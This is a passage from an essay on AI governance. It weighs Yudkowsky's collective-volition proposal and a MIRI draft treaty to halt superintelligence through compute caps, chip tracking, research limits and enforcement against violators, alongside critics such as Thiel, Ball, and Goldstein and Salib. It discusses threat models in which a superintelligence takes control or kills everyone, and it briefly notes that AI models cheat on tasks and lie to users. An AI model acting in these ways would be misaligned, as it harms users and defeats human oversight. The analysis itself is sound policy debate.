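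A standard solution is to ignore "meddlesome" preferences, meaning those about what other people do in their private lives. Lewd and Prude would then have no say in what the other reads, so Lewd would read the book and Prude would not. But both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd not, so the rule overrides a preference they share. Many people would gladly accept this, because the alternative is to let people's nosiness determine what others may read.

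The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal might reach the same result by itself. It would count only the desires that people want it to count, and a wiser Prude might be embarrassed by the wish to control Lewd's reading. But this isn't guaranteed, because some people grow more certain about how others should live the longer they think about it.

Someone also has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. If a man grows viruses at home, his neighbour isn't meddling by wanting to stop him, because a virus could kill the neighbour. But if the man says his kitchen is safe, their disagreement about the facts becomes a disagreement about whose business it is. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the paradox can return even if the procedure allows for people describing the same events differently.

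### Neighbours who like paperclips

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for leaving other people's private choices alone. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he responds to a famous AI safety example in which an AI nicknamed Clippy kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips. He asks readers to imagine humans who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money filling their garages with neatly sorted boxes of paperclips.

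Carlsmith argues that in a liberal society, people's strange values are not a problem in themselves. Clippy's murders justify fighting back because they cross a boundary that a neighbour's hobby doesn't. He warns that the more value differences people treat as grounds for force, the more they are asking for either constant coercion or a world where everyone has the same values.

Carlsmith then makes the example harder by supposing that the paperclip-lovers work so hard and cooperate so well that they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth, and eventually most of the galaxy's resources. Everyone else is safe and has plenty of space. He thinks that turning nearly everything else into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they own.

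On some definitions, such a waste would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of its potential. A guardian that protected humanity's *potential* might have to take the paperclip-lovers' property by force, although they had harmed nobody, while one that only protected people from attack would let them carry on. Carlsmith's distinction is a strong reason to prefer the second kind of guardian.

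He does not claim that this approach is a fully "neutral arbiter". Boundaries reduce the number of conflicts that need a tie-breaker, but people still have to decide where the boundaries are, including who owns what, how much to tax the rich, and when to enter a private home to stop abuse. He agrees that nobody should be free to torture conscious beings, even on their own computer.

### No bill of rights

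Yudkowsky refused to write any such boundaries into the first version of the AI. He accepted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might take the vote away from the other 20 per cent, or let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. When a reader said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that adding a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote ten rights, he expected to get at least three of them wrong.

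He also argued that a collective system could choose to become an individual one, in which everyone controls their own life, but that an individual system could never change back. Starting with the collective system therefore seemed safer to him.

This is an advantage over the God Machine's permanent lists, but it protects people only from the programmers' mistakes. A majority can also make irreversible choices. If the 80 per cent took the vote away from the other 20 per cent, that minority could not vote to restore it. A short list of rights that people could later change by a very large majority might be safer than either a permanent list or none.

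The programmers or the Last Judge could refuse to start the AI, but they could not adjust the result. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first attempt failed, he would allow them about three tries with different methods. Choosing among three results would give them a little influence over the future, and he thought more tries would start to look like rigging the outcome.

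The guardian's designers would also have to decide whose wishes to count. Yudkowsky would start with all humans then alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, may apply to some AIs as well. If people already shared the world with intelligent AIs whose interests mattered morally, it would be hard to justify leaving them out just because they were not human. Leaving them out because their values were different could justify excluding many humans too.

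That argument is persuasive, but equal votes for AIs would be easy to abuse. A company could make 10 billion copies of one AI the day before the count and outvote every human on Earth. A fair system would need a rule about copies, and the humans and AIs affected would probably disagree about what that rule should be.

### When nobody agrees

Yudkowsky did not want the AI to force an agreement if people's wishes had too little in common. He considered "humanity doesn't want anything in particular" an acceptable answer, in which case the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down. He compared the programmers' position to that of someone who can always say no, and thought humanity would then be no worse off than before.

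Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) objected that if the AI found no common volition and held back, nothing would prevent another group from building a superintelligence by a different method. Hibbard thought people's volitions would probably fail to converge. He also complained that Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), told people to stay out of political arguments about AI design, which left them no other way to stop a dangerous project.

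Hibbard did not expect a small institute to succeed before competitors such as Google and the US Department of Defense. If it did, he thought the government would take over. He recalled that in 1977 the computer scientist George Davida applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the US government threatened him with prison if he published his work.

Part of this critique is too pessimistic. The AI would not need a single volition for humanity across all its possible futures, which Hibbard doubted anyone could predict. Yudkowsky hoped for a few emergency measures that almost everyone would agree on, and preventing extinction is a good candidate. He also wanted the AI to leave options open where it couldn't predict what people would choose. Hibbard preferred a continuing exchange between people and a superintelligence that aimed at long-term human happiness. That would make mistakes easier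 to notice, but his AI would also need a formula for combining different people's happiness, so he would face the same question about the scale.

His main objection is much harder to answer, and Yudkowsky's own essay supports it. Yudkowsky wrote that growing computer power made it easier every year for careless researchers to destroy the world. If that is right, the danger keeps growing while an AI holds back.

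Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year. After ten years without an agreement, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 43 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent if the annual risk had stayed at 1 per cent. People who think the danger is exaggerated can easily accept such a delay, but those who think it is real lose if there is a deadlock.

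If the AI held back in the vote between Amira, Ben and Chloe, Chloe would get her first choice, even though Amira and Ben both prefer a treaty to doing nothing. So Chloe would have no reason to compromise. The veto dispute of 1946 had the same structure, because a country that could block punishment needed only to prevent an agreement.

Choosing a different default and requiring unanimity to change it would not help. Amira would refuse to give up surveillance if it were the default, and Ben would do the same for the treaty. Each option is somebody's favourite, so whichever one was the default would stay in place for ever.

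A supermajority requirement has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose 60 per cent of people want to ban a dangerous technology. With the same preferences, the technology goes ahead if a ban needs two-thirds of the vote, but stays banned if permission needs two-thirds.

Favouring one side can still be reasonable. Courts presume defendants innocent because convicting an innocent person seems worse than letting a guilty one go. The same reasoning supports being cautious about existential risks by default. But people who would die waiting for a cure, like those who would die before the Nanny's delay ended, could reasonably ask why the default should be one that leads to their deaths.

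A ban that expired unless a majority renewed it would spread this burden more fairly. But people would have to agree on that arrangement in advance, and Amira, Ben and Chloe might not be able to settle it by majority vote. If each of them ranked the possible defaults in the same order as the options themselves, majority voting would produce the same cycle.

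## Proposals for a treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty banning the most dangerous research was one of the options that Amira, Ben and Chloe could not agree on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty for AI. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

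Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human goals, and that companies will probably build one before anyone does. It might then kill everyone, either to remove a threat or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They want a halt that could last decades, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's plan has changed little since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits, and Scher and colleagues still concede in the July 2026 version that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

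### Whose freedom each measure limits

Training an AI means adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well. The agreement would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some existing models took more operations to train than the upper limit allows, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took about four times as many.

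| Measure | Who loses freedom | What they could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | AI companies | Train a large general model, or a medium-sized one without approval |
| Chip tracking | Anyone with more than 16 top AI chips, including some university laboratories | Keep the chips in an undeclared building, or move them without notice |
| Research restrictions | AI researchers and chip designers | Develop, teach or publish ways to make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train |
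| Verification | Researchers, data-centre owners and member states | Keep inspectors out, or (for some researchers) change jobs unobserved |
| Action against violators | Non-member states, and members that cheat | Buy AI chips freely, or try to build superintelligence without risking sanctions or attack |

Ordinary users would directly lose the least. They could keep using existing AI, and hobbyists could train small models on their own computers. But they would lose any benefits from better general models, which could matter a great deal to someone with an incurable disease. The agreement allows AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, and its technical body could permit some larger training runs for medicine.

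Companies would keep their chips and could rent them out for permitted uses. The researchers' loss is harder to compensate, because it includes the freedom to publish ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some information about atomic weapons secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the question was settled.

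One group would gain some freedom. Employees who reported violations could ignore their confidentiality agreements, and member states would offer them asylum.

### A bottleneck like uranium

The proposed treaty relies on the scarcity of AI chips, as the 1946 plan for a world atomic authority relied on the scarcity of uranium. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips. A data centre with hundreds of thousands can use as much electricity as a small city, so satellites can spot it.

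Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement can avoid watching everyone. Bostrom's freedom tag would record 8 billion people, but the agreement would count chips and track a much smaller group, so inspectors would have no reason to enter an ordinary home. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers.

The threshold of 16 chips is a compromise. A set that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. An undeclared set would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A lower threshold would be safer, but inspectors would struggle to find even clusters of 100 chips. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million top chips into China.

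### When dangerous systems need fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system would take 10^26 operations to train today and the trend continues, it would take about a third as many in a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 top chips |
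|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 100 days |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 11 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 30 hours |

After about eight and a half years, anyone could train the system without reaching even the lower limit. After ten years, a single top chip could train it in three weeks. Scher and colleagues write that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that monitoring them would certainly not be morally desirable.

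They therefore need the ban on research. If the ban slowed the trend to a factor of three every two years, each stage in the table would take twice as long to arrive, which would delay the problem but not remove it. The limits on chips are narrow only because the limits on research are broad. A breakthrough could also make the chip limits useless with almost no warning.

People can also make progress without training a new AI, by asking an existing one to do the research. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were probably not good enough for this to matter much, but warned that if later ones were, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Inspectors might now have to check what people ask their AI to do, which would invade their privacy much more than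 counting their chips.

If a dangerous system could run on a home computer, the coalition would face the same problem as in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario. It would have to watch homes or accept that it could no longer enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues do not say which they would choose, but their remark about consumer computers suggests the second.

### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. The council could act only by consensus.

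Under the agreement, a medium-sized training run needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so either can stop it. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site also needs both governments to agree, so China could presumably block an inspection in China, and the United States one in America. A deadlock therefore stops declared training but can let hidden training continue. The agreement makes up for this by relying on both countries' spies.

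Other members would have much less say. The council could amend the agreement without their votes, although it would have to explain its proposals and invite them to a conference every three years. A member could leave on a year's notice, but would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Brazilians, unlike Americans, could not vote against the president who held one of the vetoes, so on Pettit's account two foreign governments would dominate them.

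Members could act against any state, inside or outside the coalition, on "credible evidence" that it was trying to build a superintelligence. They would first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans, except in an emergency. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the state's data centres. Members that attacked would have to explain their actions publicly, stop once the danger had passed and take no territory. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

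The council would review each attack only after it happened. If it needed consensus to condemn an attack, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of veto.

The agreement also states that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. Suppose a country outside the coalition uses 2 × 10^24 operations, about half as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, to train a model that designs medicines. The coalition could treat that country as a threat to all life. The harm principle would support stopping the country if it really were building a superintelligence and if that were as dangerous as Scher and colleagues think, but it doesn't support bombing a medical project.

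### How long a halt could last

The halt is supposed to end when superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring that researchers have reliably solved problems of this kind for several years, and that there is a consensus that their methods work. They add that leaders may want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. Each extra condition would prolong the halt and shift its purpose from preventing extinction towards deciding what sort of economy people should have.

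A long halt also gives cheats more time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone secretly builds a superintelligence, and a 50 per cent chance that a secretly built one kills everyone. The risk of extinction over thirty years would be about 13 per cent. The halt would therefore be more dangerous than building superintelligence openly now if doing so carried a 10 per cent risk, but much safer if it carried a 50 per cent risk, provided that little danger remained when the halt ended.

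If better inspection cut the yearly chance of a secret project succeeding to 0.2 per cent, the risk over thirty years would fall to about 3 per cent. The case for the halt therefore depends heavily on how intrusive the inspectors can be, which makes it harder to defend the agreement as both mild and effective.

### Peace and safety

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, thinks that people who warn of catastrophe are preparing the way for a tyrant. He argued this in four private lectures in 2025, which Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports from recordings. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is an evil ruler who appears before the world ends. Thiel expects this ruler to talk constantly about Armageddon, promise "peace and safety", and take over the world through Hobbes's Leviathan. He calls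 Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because he thinks they argue for a world government that would stop science.

The argument doesn't depend on the theology. People frightened of extinction will accept almost any arrangement that promises to prevent it, and in their hurry they won't look closely at the terms. In a passage that Arc quotes, Thiel says this makes it "much more likely that you get an unjust peace". Like Bostrom's singleton, a worldwide arrangement would leave people nowhere to go if they later regretted it, and there would never be a clear time to dismantle it.

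Thiel also thinks that stopping technology would be dangerous in itself. *EA as Antichrist*, a post that sets out his reasoning, explains that without growth people would fight over a fixed stock of resources, and that AI seems to be the only likely source of growth in the near future. If AI would add one percentage point a year to growth, a thirty-year halt would leave people about 26 per cent poorer than they would have been without it.

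By 2026 Thiel had made his target more specific. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in which the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who appeals to existential risk, and worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums would give him the means to govern. Lichtenberg objects that this villain looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith once its supporters are said to serve the Antichrist.

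Both complaints are fair, but Thiel could still be right despite his interest in the conclusion. The pandemic surveys support his claim about fear, since worried people were more willing to give up their rights. Parts of the agreement should also worry him, such as its unlimited duration and the council's power to rewrite it.

However, the council would be far from a world state. It could not tax anyone, and its two members would be rivals who could each block the other. No world government has grown out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its inspections. Thiel's argument is a good reason to read a treaty's terms carefully and to make it easier to amend or leave. It is a weaker reason to have no treaty, because the same reasoning would have meant refusing inspections of nuclear plants.

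Thiel himself recognises that tyranny could come from somewhere other than a world state. He calls the United States the natural candidate both to become the Antichrist's empire and to hold it back. A country that won a race to superintelligence would be an even stronger candidate to become that empire.

### A government that reacts

In Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House official, objects that no other general-purpose technology has arrived amid such an obsession with its dangers. His argument counts against a treaty, though the essay is not about one.

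Ball thinks the hard part is changing institutions so that people can benefit from AI. An AI might design a separate drug for each patient, for example, but regulators approve drugs by testing the same one on many people. If governments keep the old rules and add new ones for AI, honest people will lose many of the benefits, while criminals will ignore the rules. Ball wants a society that builds new institutions and aims higher, rather than one based on "preemptive safety" and endless risk management.

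He accepts that AI will need some guardrails. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he called AI-designed bioweapons a real threat and said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years. But he also said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses.

Ball's point about criminals is persuasive for anything a person can do on a laptop, but much less so for training that needs thousands of chips and its own power lines, which no criminal could easily hide. His objection will grow stronger if the amount of computing needed keeps falling.

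The Siracusa Principles similarly rule out emergency measures against merely potential dangers. But voters can react to a warning as well as to a disaster. If most of them asked for a ban on superintelligence, a government that imposed one would be reactive in Ball's sense.

### Institutions that correct their mistakes

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), make the most general case for doing without special institutions. They argue that markets and democracy are the best way to manage even a far future with very advanced AI and colonies in space. Marx looked at early factories and predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could solve. They say he was right about some of the problems but did not foresee how liberal countries would respond, for example by creating the welfare state. They suspect that people who now call for radical measures are repeating his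 mistake.

Much of Goldstein and Salib's argument is about correcting errors. Voters often know little about policy, but they only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, not recognise the best policy in advance. Losers accept the result because they may win next time, so every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors will matter more in future, because people will be less sure what to do and bad rulers will find it easier to entrench themselves.

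They are also suspicious of long pauses. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so a society that stopped to think for that long would first have to prevent that growth. They ask whether this would mean banning AI development. They also point out that the usual lock-in scenario requires one institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed, and that elections, rights and divided government help to prevent one from emerging.

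They do not discuss the MIRI agreement, but their argument applies to it. If superintelligence would be safe, competing companies would find this out by building it, whereas under a halt people might never learn that the halt was unnecessary. Companies and officials whose work depended on the halt would also have reasons to keep it, and no electorate could vote the council out.

The obvious reply is that a society can correct a mistake only if it survives it. Suppose a country makes ten important decisions and has a 20 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. It will make two mistakes on average, and it may do very well if voters can reverse them. If every mistake were fatal, its chance of surviving all ten decisions would be about 11 per cent. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters caused by people misusing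 AI, but could not recover from a superintelligence that took control.

Goldstein and Salib's treatment of harm to others has the same gap. They say such harms almost never affect everyone everywhere, and give the example of a car crash. That is true of car crashes, but extinction would affect everyone, and the taxes and lawsuits they favour as remedies would come too late.

Still, the reply works only if people cannot learn from smaller mistakes before the fatal one. AI models already cheat on tasks and lie to their users, and companies can study these failures and try to fix them. If failures grow worse gradually, ordinary politics may have time to respond. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once an AI is too capable for people to recover from a failure. Most of the disagreement about the treaty is over this claim, which nobody can test safely.

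Liberal institutions could do more to correct the treaty. For example, legislatures could insist that it expire unless they renew it, instead of leaving everything to two governments.

### One prohibition or one project

Some people who worry about an AI race want to replace it with a single project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of all such work. The project might use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, which would amount to a ban. The report warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving things as they are.

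*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar national project that would absorb friendly companies and block hostile ones. Barnett and Scher also worked on the MIRI agreement.

| | Treaty | National project |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may build superintelligence** | Nobody, until the halt ends | The government that runs the project |
| **Whom it restricts** | Companies, researchers and states almost everywhere | Competitors at home, and foreign ones if the government can stop them |
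| **Who can check those in charge** | Two rival governments check each other | Courts, legislators and voters in one country |
| **What happens if it fails** | Someone may build a superintelligence in secret | The project may build a dangerous one itself |

The treaty would restrict more people in more countries than a national project would, and it would give the coalition a right to use force that the project would not need. But the project would concentrate more power if it succeeded, because one government would have a machine that might do almost anything, whereas the treaty gives two governments the power to stop others from building superintelligence. Courts and voters could restrain the government with the machine at first, but a leader with a loyal superintelligence might no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers.

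Scher and colleagues make the same point about private companies. They estimate that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A national project would put the president or a few officials in that position.

A race to build the project could also start a war. Ball asks how China would respond if the United States openly declared a plan to use AI for lasting supremacy, and thinks the plan's supporters have not worked out an answer. The two governments would have less to fear from each other under a treaty that kept either from winning the race.

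However, the difference may not last. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If the treaty ended that way, people would still have to decide who controlled the project, though they would have had longer to think about it.

### Talks, a lawsuit and public opinion

By December 2026, no government had adopted anything like the MIRI agreement. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". This was some progress, since secure communication between officials is an early step in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty.

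Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front". The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither side announced inspections or a limit on training, which are the parts of a treaty that would reduce anyone's freedom.

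On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit uses California's law on unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the dangers. A court gives both sides a hearing and a right of appeal, which is more than the treaty would give a suspected violator. But a US court cannot stop Chinese laboratories, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

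Opinion polls suggest that many Americans would support some kind of halt. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, although people can think that without wanting a halt.

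The 2025 question used the phrase "until it is proven safe", which requires people to give up very little. Support would probably be lower if the question mentioned delayed cures, limits on research and air strikes on foreign data centres. The 64 per cent also combines two answers, and people who want to wait for proof of safety could later disagree with those who never want superintelligence.

If the poll is roughly right, a ban would involve little paternalism. Even if all of the 5 per cent understood and accepted the danger, they would be a smaller minority than the ten smokers on the ship. But the poll covered only Americans, and about 96 per cent of the people a worldwide halt would bind live elsewhere.
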